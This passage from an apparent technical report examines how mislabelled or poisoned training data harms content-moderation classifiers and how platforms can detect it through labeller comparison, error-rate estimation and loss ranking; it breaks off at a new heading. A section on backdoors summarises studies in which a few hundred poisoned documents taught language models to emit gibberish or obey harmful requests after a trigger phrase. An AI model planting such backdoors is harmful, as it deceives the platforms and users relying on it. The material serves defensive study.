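Gupta and colleagues then trained four BERT-family language models, all small by 2024 standards, to recognise toxic comments in Civil Comments. They defined slices by theme and true label, such as non-toxic comments about Buddhists, and flipped two thirds of the labels in one slice at a time. If the models had behaved like the idealised classifier, they would have misclassified every comment in the slice.

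The damage depended heavily on the size of the slice. In a slice of 5,541 comments, accuracy fell by an average of 79 percentage points. In the slice of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, it fell by an average of 48 points, though BERT Tiny lost only 2 and the larger BERT Medium lost 82. In the smallest slices, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average.

The smallest slices probably escaped because the models never learned to treat them as separate categories, and instead based their predictions mostly on similar comments outside the slice, which had correct labels. But a model that doesn't learn a slice's wrong labels will also tend not to learn its correct ones, so it will handle the slice badly if the slice needs different treatment. Larger models learned smaller slices. This trend suggests that improving a classifier can also make it better at learning one labeller's mistakes, though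 the results come from old models, and *Fragile Giants* did not test the much larger language models that platforms now use.

### Why overall accuracy barely moves

Overall accuracy is an average over all kinds of posts, weighted by how common each kind is. If a slice makes up a fraction β of the test set and performance elsewhere stays the same, then

loss of overall accuracy = β × loss of accuracy in the slice ≤ β.

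In OpenAI's sample, where 0.04% of prompts were found to involve self-harm, a classifier could go from catching every self-harm prompt to catching none while its accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points. Recall is more sensitive because it is measured only on violations. In the running example, the slice holds 8% of all violations, so missing all of it lowers recall by at most 8 percentage points. A platform might notice that drop, but it could not tell from recall alone that the missed violations all used the same slang.

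*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) provides an example from outside moderation. The task was to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, to "car" and trained a small neural network. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with correct labels.

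The overall corruption rate was only 0.5%, but the training set contained only about 182 trucks, and Dahme had mislabelled roughly 26% of them. That is less than the half that the formula would require if trucks were easy to recognise, but they probably were not. If 60% of the recordings that sounded like a truck were trucks and the rest were cars, mislabelling 26% of the trucks would leave only 44% of those recordings labelled "truck", and "car" would become the better guess.

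The unchanged accuracy needs careful interpretation. A program that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time, and the original network was only about three points better than that. If the network had recognised most trucks at first, missing nearly all of them after the labels were changed should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. Since accuracy did not move, the network may already have been confusing many trucks with other vehicles, or small improvements elsewhere may have hidden the loss. Dahme also reports a test with 192 changed truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set, which makes the results for larger numbers of changed labels hard to interpret. None of this affects the upper limit on the visible loss, which assumes only that performance on the other classes stays the same.

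Dahme notes that separate error rates for each class would expose the missing trucks. But a moderation classifier usually has only two classes, "violating" and "harmless", so standard reports don't show the error rate for posts that use a particular slang term or dialect unless someone has defined those posts as a separate group.

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at the level of single comments. The researchers corrupted the training data so that classifiers would pass particular misogynistic comments. On two datasets, a small fraction of malicious examples could be enough to achieve this, and the effect carried over to other models. Performance on other comments was virtually unaffected, so an overall test score would not reveal such an attack.

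It is harder to say how often such attacks work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that researchers usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen targets, although some targets are far easier to attack than others. They argue that defenders should find and protect the most vulnerable examples in advance. For a moderation platform, these might be posts that already score close to the threshold, since a small change in the labels can move them across it.

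Not all corruption is so well hidden. Liang, Cheng and colleagues, in *FABLE*, tried to make abusive-language classifiers both less fair and less accurate by corrupting training examples from one group. They measured two gaps between comments associated with Black and white people: the difference in how often the classifier flagged comments, and the difference in how much of the real abuse it caught. On a set of 16,672 comments, the results were:

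| Classifier | Accuracy before → after | Gap in flag rates, in points | Gap in abuse caught, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| HateBERT | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| BERT trained to reduce bias | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |

The gaps for BERT and HateBERT grew by less than one percentage point, while accuracy fell by eight to ten points, a drop any platform would notice. The BERT version with built-in bias correction fared worst on fairness, so such a correction does not protect against corrupted labels. As in the vehicle study, the starting point was weak. Only 27.4% of the comments were toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would have been 72.6% accurate.

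This differs from the vehicle study partly because Liang and colleagues wanted accuracy to fall. A labeller who makes errors in only one slice of the data doesn't lower accuracy on the rest. Stable accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are sound, though a sudden drop is a good reason to inspect them.

### Does the number of wrong labels matter, or their share?

In the running example, the effect on the trained model depends on the share of the slice that is mislabelled. Recent research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a chosen feature is present, has instead emphasised the absolute number of bad examples.

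In the best-known study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter models trained on the standard amount of text for their size. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned existing chatbots to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

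The number 250 does not carry over to moderation. These models generated text, and the experiments covered only a few simple behaviours. More importantly, the trigger phrase appeared only in poisoned examples, so the "slice" of text containing it was 100% poisoned, and adding clean text without the phrase could not change that. On a platform, other labellers usually label some examples of the same slang term or dialect correctly, which lowers the share of wrong labels in that slice.

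The two views are largely compatible, because the effect of the labeller's errors depends on their share of the slice and hardly at all on their share of the whole dataset. In the running example, the labeller marked all 1,000 posts in the slice as acceptable. Adding a million correctly labelled posts without the slang term would leave the slice's score at zero. Adding about 1,670 correctly labelled posts with the term, with the same proportion of violations, would bring the score back above 0.5.

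The number of wrong labels still matters, because a classifier needs enough examples to learn to recognise the slice. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the same two thirds of every slice, yet did far more damage in the large ones. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines robustness for a single prediction as the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to give a chosen example the desired result. The corresponding number for the slice in the running example is 301.

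Adding correctly labelled data can even strengthen the effect of a fixed set of mislabelled examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in one corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The trained classifier labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7"; those digits had never appeared in training with both the patch and the wrong label. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

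Before the addition, the classifier could explain the wrong labels by the shape of the digits as well as by the patch. The new images had the same shapes and correct labels, which left the patch as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. In different letters from theirs, the strength of the learned backdoor is

*S* = 1 / (1 + *C*/*W* + *C*/(*D* + *mN*)),

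where *W* is the number of bad examples, *N* is the number of clean ones and *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. *C* and *D* are constants, and *D* is much smaller than *C*. With the values they use for illustration (*C* = 1,500 and *D* = 50), 5,000 bad examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If there are only 100 bad examples, no amount of clean data can raise it above about 0.06.

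This fits most of their experiments, in which a minimum number of bad examples was needed and closely matching clean data had the strongest effect. In one test on a language model with eight billion parameters, the minimum was about 500 bad examples alongside 100,000 clean ones. The regression model does not explain why one of the language models, given enough bad examples, learned the behaviour without any clean data.

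Other evidence suggests that the share of bad examples matters. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on chatbots trained from human preferences, in which a general backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, adding more clean data also reduced the effect once bad examples became so rare that many training steps included none.

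Clarke and colleagues' digit experiment suggests a problem for platforms with otherwise good labels, although they did not test moderation data. If a labeller approves threats that contain a certain slang term, correct labels on similar threats without the term could help the classifier learn that the term makes a threat acceptable. The classifier could then approve kinds of threats that this labeller never saw, as long as they contained the term.

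## Comparing labellers with one another

A labeller who passes every threat containing a particular slang term does the most damage, and is unlikely to be noticed, in a queue where few other people label such posts. To find this labeller, a platform needs other people's labels on the same posts. It can then estimate each labeller's reliability without knowing the correct label for any post, provided the labellers do not make the same mistakes.

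### Overlapping assignments

Suppose a platform sends some posts to two labellers, picked at random from a group of four, and doesn't tell them which posts these are. In these invented counts, each labeller shares 3,000 ordinary posts and 90 posts containing the slang term with the other three:

| Labeller | Ordinary posts: passed, partner flagged | Ordinary posts: flagged, partner passed | Slang posts: passed, partner flagged | Slang posts: flagged, partner passed |
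|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 60 | 2 | 25 |
| B | 61 | 57 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 55 | 59 | 66 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 2 | 24 |

Over all shared posts, C disagrees with partners 5.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 4.7% to 4.8% for the other labellers. On slang posts, C disagrees 74% of the time, almost always by passing a post the partner flagged. Each disagreement counts against both labellers, so A, B and D also look worse on slang posts than they are. Breaking the counts down by partner would show that nearly all their disagreements on these posts are with C.

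The table cannot show that C is wrong, because C may be the only one of the four who read last month's policy update. Dropping whoever disagrees most is therefore a poor remedy, and Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that it always appears to work. Removing the biggest outlier raises average agreement whatever the quality of that person's labels, and this can be repeated until only one labeller is left.

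Comparing labellers on shared posts is fair only if the platform assigns posts at random. If the routing software gives one labeller the hardest posts, that labeller will disagree with partners more often, regardless of skill. Labellers who choose their own posts can also arrange to be paired with a friend. The platform also has to hide which posts are shared, or a saboteur can label those correctly and mislabel the rest.

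Specialist queues need extra double-labelling. A random 5% of the running example's 1,000 slang posts is only 50 posts, too few to compare several labellers, so the platform should double-label a larger share of the slices it worries about. Some of the second labels should come from outside the specialist team, whose members may all misread the policy in the same way.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

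A platform could count each labeller's errors if it knew the true labels, and could weight the labellers' votes to work out the true labels if it knew their error rates. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates both when neither is known. It was developed for patient records, where the patient's true response may be unknown. It starts with estimated labels, uses them to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the label estimates, and repeats.

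Each labeller gets a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the labeller might give. A labeller who catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts has the rows (0.90, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.95). Write π*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) for the probability that labeller *j* gives the label *l* to a post whose true label is *k*, *pₖ* for the share of posts whose true label is *k*, and *lᵢⱼ* for the label that *j* gave post *i*. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed labels, is

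*L* = ∏*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* *pₖ* ∏*ⱼ* π*ⱼ*(*k*, *lᵢⱼ*),

where the last product covers only the labellers who saw the post. The method looks for the error rates and shares that make *L* as large as possible, by alternating between two steps.

**Estimate the true labels.** For each post, the probability that its true label is *k* is

*Tᵢ*(*k*) = *pₖ* ∏*ⱼ* π*ⱼ*(*k*, *lᵢⱼ*) / Σ*ₘ* *pₘ* ∏*ⱼ* π*ⱼ*(*m*, *lᵢⱼ*).

**Estimating the labellers.** The new *pₖ* is the average of *Tᵢ*(*k*) over all posts. The new π*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) is the sum of *Tᵢ*(*k*) over the posts that *j* labelled *l*, divided by the sum of *Tᵢ*(*k*) over all the posts that *j* labelled.

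The usual starting guess for *T* is the share of labellers who voted for each label. This guess matters because swapping "violating" and "harmless" throughout the model leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from the votes normally leads to the solution in which most labellers are right.

Here is one round with three labellers and ten posts. The last two columns give the estimated probability that each post is a violation.

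| A | B | C | Number of posts | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| flag | flag | pass | 2 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| flag | pass | pass | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| pass | flag | pass | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| pass | pass | flag | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| pass | pass | pass | 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities of violation for the ten posts add up to 4.33, so the estimated share of violations is 0.433. The posts that A flagged account for 3.67 of that total, so A's estimated catch rate is 3.67/4.33, or 84.6%. The probabilities of being harmless add up to 5.67, and the posts that A flagged account for 1.33 of that, so A's estimated false flag rate is 1.33/5.67, or 23.5%. B has the same estimated rates as A. C has an estimated catch rate of 53.8% and an estimated false flag rate of 11.8%.

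For a post that A and B flagged and C passed, the calculation gives 0.433 × 0.846 × 0.846 × 0.462 = 0.143 if the post is a violation and 0.567 × 0.235 × 0.235 × 0.882 = 0.028 if it is harmless. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.143/(0.143 + 0.028), or 0.84. The new probabilities raise the estimated catch rates of A and B to 91% and lower C's to 49%. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

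Ten posts are far too few for real use because the method must estimate many parameters. With *N* labellers and *K* categories, the confusion matrices have *NK*(*K* − 1) free entries (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013), or 190,000 for 500 labellers and 20 policy categories. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) addresses the resulting overfitting with models that pool information between labellers.

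A single matrix per labeller also averages over slices. In the running example, a labeller who approves every violation containing the slang term but makes no other mistakes still catches 92% of violations in a random mix of posts. The platform has to fit the model to the slice separately to see that the labeller catches none of the violations there.

### Scoring spammers and careless workers

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose labels do not depend on the content. They condense the confusion matrix into one score,

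score = (catch rate + pass rate on harmless posts − 1)².

The expression in brackets equals 1 − *a* − *b* in Menon and colleagues' formula, so a score of 0 means the labels carry no information. A labeller who passes every post therefore scores 0, however rare violations are. A perfect labeller scores 1, and so does one who gets every post wrong, since the method can detect the pattern and reverse the labels. The labeller in the running example scores 0.85 overall and 0 within the slang slice.

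Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm that removes likely spammers and re-estimates everything from the remaining labellers. They designed it for crowds in which many people click at random. It doesn't need any posts with known answers.

MACE, the method of Hovy and colleagues, models carelessness post by post. With probability θⱼ, labeller *j* does the work and gives the true label. Otherwise *j* ignores the post and picks a label by personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. On three crowdsourced language tasks with expert answers, the better version's estimates of θ had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with labellers' accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement with other labellers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, correlated well with accuracy on one task but at only 0.13 on another, where nearly everyone correctly chose from a small number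 of labels. Moderation data can cause the same problem because most posts are harmless.

MACE assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer, so it can only treat a conscientious moderator who misreads a dialect as somewhat careless.

Another option is to treat a classifier as one more labeller, a variant that *CROWDLAB* (2022) includes among its comparisons. This gives every post a second label, but a classifier trained on a biased labeller's work may reproduce that labeller's errors.

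### When labellers share a mistake

All these calculations multiply the labellers' probabilities together. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, this assumes that a labeller's answer depends on a post only through its true label, and that labellers' errors are independent once that label is fixed. If three labellers mislabel the same 10% of posts in the same way, their majority is wrong on all 10%, instead of the 2.8% expected from independent errors, and they never disagree. The Dawid and Skene method would rate all three as perfect, and a fourth labeller who was always right would appear to be wrong 10% of the time.

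The ten posts above show how easily this happens. Suppose that only the two posts everyone flagged are real violations, and that the two flagged by A and B alone are jokes between siblings, which a faulty guide had told both to treat as threats. Then C caught every violation and wrongly flagged one harmless post, while A and B each wrongly flagged three. Yet the method estimated that C misses half of all violations.

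Labellers can make the same errors innocently, because a vendor trained them from one faulty guide, or deliberately, because they agreed to approve one group's posts. If colluding workers supply most of the labels in a queue, a method that compares labellers will treat their shared answer as the truth and lower an honest colleague's score each time that colleague flags a violation the others approved.

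Workers who have no contact can also produce matching labels by pasting the task into the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes measuring how much two workers' labels have in common beyond what a language model's answer predicts. On the subjective tasks it tested, two people's labels had more in common by this measure than a person's and a model's, provided the comparison answer came from that same model. A worker whose labels have nothing extra in common with anyone else's may therefore be submitting a model's output.

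When two moderators make the same errors more often than chance predicts, the errors may have a shared cause. If each independently misses 5% of violations, both should miss about 2.5 of every 1,000. Forty joint misses per 1,000 would suggest a shared cause, which could be collusion, shared training or a batch of hard posts. Counting joint misses also requires someone outside the pair to establish which posts are violations.

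Statistical models can account for dependence between labellers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of labellers that measures how strongly they tend to vote together, and lets it differ between toxic and harmless posts. The paper also shows mathematically why adding more labellers may not help. In one scenario, every labeller does better than chance, but on a fixed share of posts they give the wrong answer together. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, so it mislabels those posts however many labellers vote, while a method that models the dependence can recognise the shared error.

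The test used six language models and 4,000 comments, sampled equally from four levels of toxicity. Majority voting matched the crowd's label on 69% of test comments, weighted voting on 72% and the dependence model on 79%. This gain relies on the pattern of votes differing between toxic and harmless posts. If every labeller misreads a joke as a threat, the joke gets the same votes as a genuine threat, and no calculation on the votes can separate the two.

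### How independent are language models?

Language models can make the same errors even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

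A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent labellers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of labellers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers, including some from a safety dataset.

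| Study | Labellers | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, 2 prompts each | chatbot answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | chatbot answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | the same three | chatbot answers, safety data | 0.60 | 1.4 |

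With an error correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of models would give no more information than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid and Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote at 72.0%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The exact figures may not carry over to moderation, because neither task is moderation and the majority answer from 100 people on such sentence pairs is not always correct.

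On the safety data, which come closest to moderation, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding weaker open models helped because they made different mistakes. A mixed group of eleven models was worth 3.1 independent labellers, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of labellers, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. A platform looking for a biased or colluding group should therefore examine each pair of labellers separately.

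Models used to label moderation data can err in the same direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that, on a set of tweets, Mistral labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful ones as hate speech and Qwen 53.3%. Zephyr mislabelled 23.9% of them but missed far more of the real hate speech. Even if the three models made their errors independently, a majority vote would flag about 44% of the non-hateful tweets, nearly twice as many as Zephyr alone.

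*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Its language models agreed with one another about harmful election posts more than its human labellers did, which it treats as a sign of reliability. Consistent labels are useful, but all seven models that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged comments containing "you", so a panel of them would probably have agreed on many of the same mistakes. Agreement with people is also an unreliable way to pick the best model. When both models were set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Claude Haiku matched the crowd's labels better than Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Gemma's labels reproduced the crowd's trend across a thread, but Haiku's showed the opposite trend.

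### Language models as second opinions

A language model that is too biased to replace human labellers can still help find their mistakes, if people check what it flags. In the best-known early test, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave four language models, including GPT-4, four differently worded prompts each and averaged the resulting probabilities. The 640 examples came from four datasets whose labels recorded whether a text was consistent with its source. Where the models' averaged prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either label.

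The models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the review found that 6% to 21% of all labels were wrong. Many disagreements were therefore the models' mistakes, but when the models gave their preferred label a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Removing or reversing confidently disputed labels in separate training data improved a small model's performance by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help.

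The researchers reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find errors that the models and the original labellers shared. The true error rates may therefore be higher than they reported. In moderation, a label poisoned to match a common bias of language models would pass this check.

The direction of disagreements between labellers also matters. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to relabel 7,838 texts that people had already checked for hate. The model's labels differed from the human labels on 13.6% of the texts, and in 70% of those cases the model labelled a text hateful that people had labelled non-hateful. Some of these texts may be hate that people missed, but a model that over-flags would produce the same pattern. Accepting its corrections automatically could therefore replace scattered human errors with consistent over-flagging.

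*JABER* (2026) tries to address this by jointly estimating whether the existing label is correct and whether the models reviewing it share a persistent bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, much as a platform would test its human labellers on posts with known answers.

People who review disputed labels should decide before they see the model's answer, or they may just follow it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that used this procedure to identify speakers' attributes from text. Its human labellers were usually right when they assigned an attribute but often missed about half of the cases, and the model found some of those they missed. A model could similarly help catch violations that tired moderators let through.

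The review also needs some undisputed posts. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a study of emotion labels, GPT-5.6 assessed 180 suspicious examples mixed with 60 unsuspicious ones and was not told which were which. If a reviewer rejects the undisputed labels almost as often as the suspicious ones, the flags are little help in locating errors.

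## Ranking training examples by loss

Comparing labellers works only where several people label the same posts, and many posts have only one labeller. The moderation classifier can be used to check those labels too. Its loss on a post is high when it assigns a low probability to the post's label, so staff can review the posts with the highest losses first.

### Why wrong labels start with a high loss

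Early in training, thousands of correctly labelled threats push the classifier in the same direction, so it soon learns what they have in common. A harmless joke mislabelled "violating" pushes against all the similar jokes with correct labels, so its loss stays high for a while. A large classifier can eventually lower that loss by memorising the joke, but it usually learns the common patterns first.

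Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, followed this process on 50,000 small photographs that crowd workers had sorted into ten classes. For each photograph they used the worst label it had received, and 40% of these labels were wrong. They measured the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.98 after two passes through the training data but had fallen to 0.76 after 40 passes, when the network reproduced 99% of the wrong labels.

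### Scoring three posts by hand

The simplest score is the loss itself, −ln(*p*), which researchers call the cross-entropy loss.

An alternative is the logit margin. Before it produces probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The margin is

margin = (largest logit of any other class) − (logit of the class on the label),

and it is positive when the classifier prefers another class. Suppose a label gets a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 however the remaining 0.8 is divided. If it all goes to one rival class, the margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, a strong sign of a mix-up between two classes. If eight classes get 0.1 each, the margin is −0.69, because the label is still the classifier's best guess. With only two classes the margin is always ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which puts posts in exactly the same order as the loss.

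Because memorisation happens late in training, a score can also combine predictions from several passes. An engineer can average the losses or the margins, or average the probabilities and compute one score from the result. Here are three invented posts from a run with three passes. The margin in the last column comes from the average probability.

| Post | Label | Probability of the label after each pass | Final loss | Average loss | Average probability | Margin |
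|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke between siblings | violating (wrong) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Recipe | harmless (right) | 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −2.36 |
| Threat in rare slang | violating (right) | 0.15, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

For the joke, the average loss is (2.30 + 1.20 + 0.11)/3 = 1.20, and the margin is ln(0.567/0.433) = 0.27.

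The final loss is misleading here because it is lower for the joke, which is mislabeled, than for the threat, which is labeled correctly. Averaging the loss clearly separates the joke from the recipe, but not from the threat. The joke looks slightly more suspicious by average loss, while the threat looks slightly more suspicious by margin. A person who reads both posts can quickly tell which label is wrong, but a program that deletes everything at the top of the list will delete a correct label along with the wrong one.

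### Cross-validation and confident learning

Out-of-sample predictions are another way to avoid memorisation. In five-fold cross-validation, an engineer splits the data into five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and uses each model to score the part it wasn't trained on. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a system in 2023 that did this with two halves and flagged every post whose label differed from the prediction.

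Simple agreement between labellers and auditors, as a measure of label quality, has the same weakness as overall accuracy when violations are rare. For each category, auditors instead checked ten posts labelled "violating", to find wrongful flags, and ten that the model scored above 0.5, to find missed violations. The second group depends on the model's scores, so it excludes violations that both the labeller and the model miss.

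Flagging every post whose label differs from the prediction, as OpenAI did, treats a prediction of 0.51 like one of 0.99. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced in *Confident Learning*, sets a separate threshold for each class and estimates how many labels are wrong. It starts from out-of-sample probabilities. The threshold for class *k* is the average probability of *k* among the posts that carry the label *k*:

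*tₖ* = (1/*Nₖ*) Σ *pᵢ*(*k*), summed over the *Nₖ* posts with the label *k*.

Suppose posts labeled "violating" get an average probability of violation of 0.60, and posts labeled "harmless" get an average probability of harmlessness of 0.90. These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. A post counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the more probable class.

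Suppose models that weren't trained on the three posts give the joke a 0.94 probability of being harmless, the recipe 0.98 and the threat 0.85. The joke counts as harmless despite its label, so the method records a probable error. The recipe also counts as harmless, which matches its label. The method doesn't count the threat, because 0.85 is below the 0.90 threshold and 0.15 is below the 0.60 threshold.

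The next step scales up the counts to include posts that reached no threshold. If *Cᵢⱼ* is the number of posts with the label *i* that count towards class *j*, then

estimated number of posts with the label *i* that belong to *j* = *Nᵢ* × *Cᵢⱼ* / Σₘ *Cᵢₘ*.

If 1,000 posts carry the label "violating", 700 of them reach a threshold, and 70 of those count as harmless, the method estimates 1,000 × 70/700 = 100 wrong labels. Pruning by class, one version of the method, then removes the 100 posts with the lowest probability for their label. The threat in rare slang may be among them, even though it never counted as an error.

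Northcutt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions confident learning flags all the wrong labels and no correct ones. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on a post's true class, so every violation is equally likely to be labelled "harmless", regardless of its content. A labeller who marks threats as harmless only when they contain a particular slang term breaks that assumption.

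### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) breaks each detection method down into three choices: whether the model has trained on the example it scores, how to measure disagreement between the label and the prediction, and how to combine the results of different passes. For instance, picking the examples with the highest loss at the end of ordinary training combines in-sample scoring, cross-entropy loss and results from the last pass only. The breakdown also revealed combinations that nobody had tried, and the paper tests eight of them.

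The data were five sets of images and seven tables of numbers or categories, such as credit card transactions and heart monitor measurements, with no text. Each method could flag only as many examples as there were wrong labels, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. Random picking would miss 80% if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The fixed limit stops a method from looking good merely because it flags more, though a platform doesn't know its number of wrong labels in advance.

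The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that three methods missed. The confident learning column uses pruning by class with out-of-sample predictions.

| Data and type of error | Labels wrong | Margin, averaged probabilities | Final loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, random wrong class | 20% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photos, random wrong class | 20% | 9.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
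| CIFAR-10, one fixed wrong class | 20% | 6.1 | 13.3 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one fixed wrong class | 20% | 17.7 | 49.3 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, combined crowd labels | 9% | 23.4 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst crowd labels | 40% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Clothing photos, real errors | 38% | 28.4 | 32.3 | 38.4 |
| Food photos, real errors | 19% | 35.1 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Table of letter shapes, random wrong class | 20% | 3.7 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
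| Table of heart monitoring, random wrong class | 20% | 30.6 | 45.4 | 40.7 |

The logit margin computed from averaged probabilities was the most reliable choice over all 17 tests, though not the best in each. Its advantage was largest when all the mislabeled examples from a class had been given the same wrong label. Real errors were harder to find than random ones at similar error rates. In CIFAR-10N, about 17% of a single crowd worker's labels were wrong, and voting among several workers reduced this to 9%. The method missed 23% of the errors that remained, compared with 13% of those in the worst crowd labels, probably because voting had already removed the errors that were easy to find.

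Out-of-sample scoring often made error detection worse. With one fixed wrong class in CIFAR-10, the averaged margin missed 8.3% of errors in-sample and 18.7% out-of-sample. Pickler and colleagues suggest this happens because each model trains on less data, and because one model may be more confident than another, which distorts a ranking that mixes their scores. Out-of-sample scoring did improve single-pass scores on three tables where the networks had memorised many wrong labels.

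That exception may explain why Li and colleagues got a different result. They deliberately trained for long enough to memorise the errors, and on the worst crowd labels out-of-sample confident learning reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the loss at the end of training. But the loss after the second pass had reached 0.98 without any extra training. A platform that saves its classifier's predictions during training can therefore get much of the benefit of cross-validation without the extra training.

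Less of the benchmark applies to moderation than its headline suggests, because a basic moderation classifier has only two classes. With two classes, the margin and the loss rank examples identically once the probabilities are averaged, and the published results for both methods are the same on the two-class credit card fraud and mushroom datasets. Averaging still reduced the share of errors missed, from 13.6% to 11.5% on the fraud data and from 2.7% to 0.2% on the mushroom data.

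### Text and human mistakes

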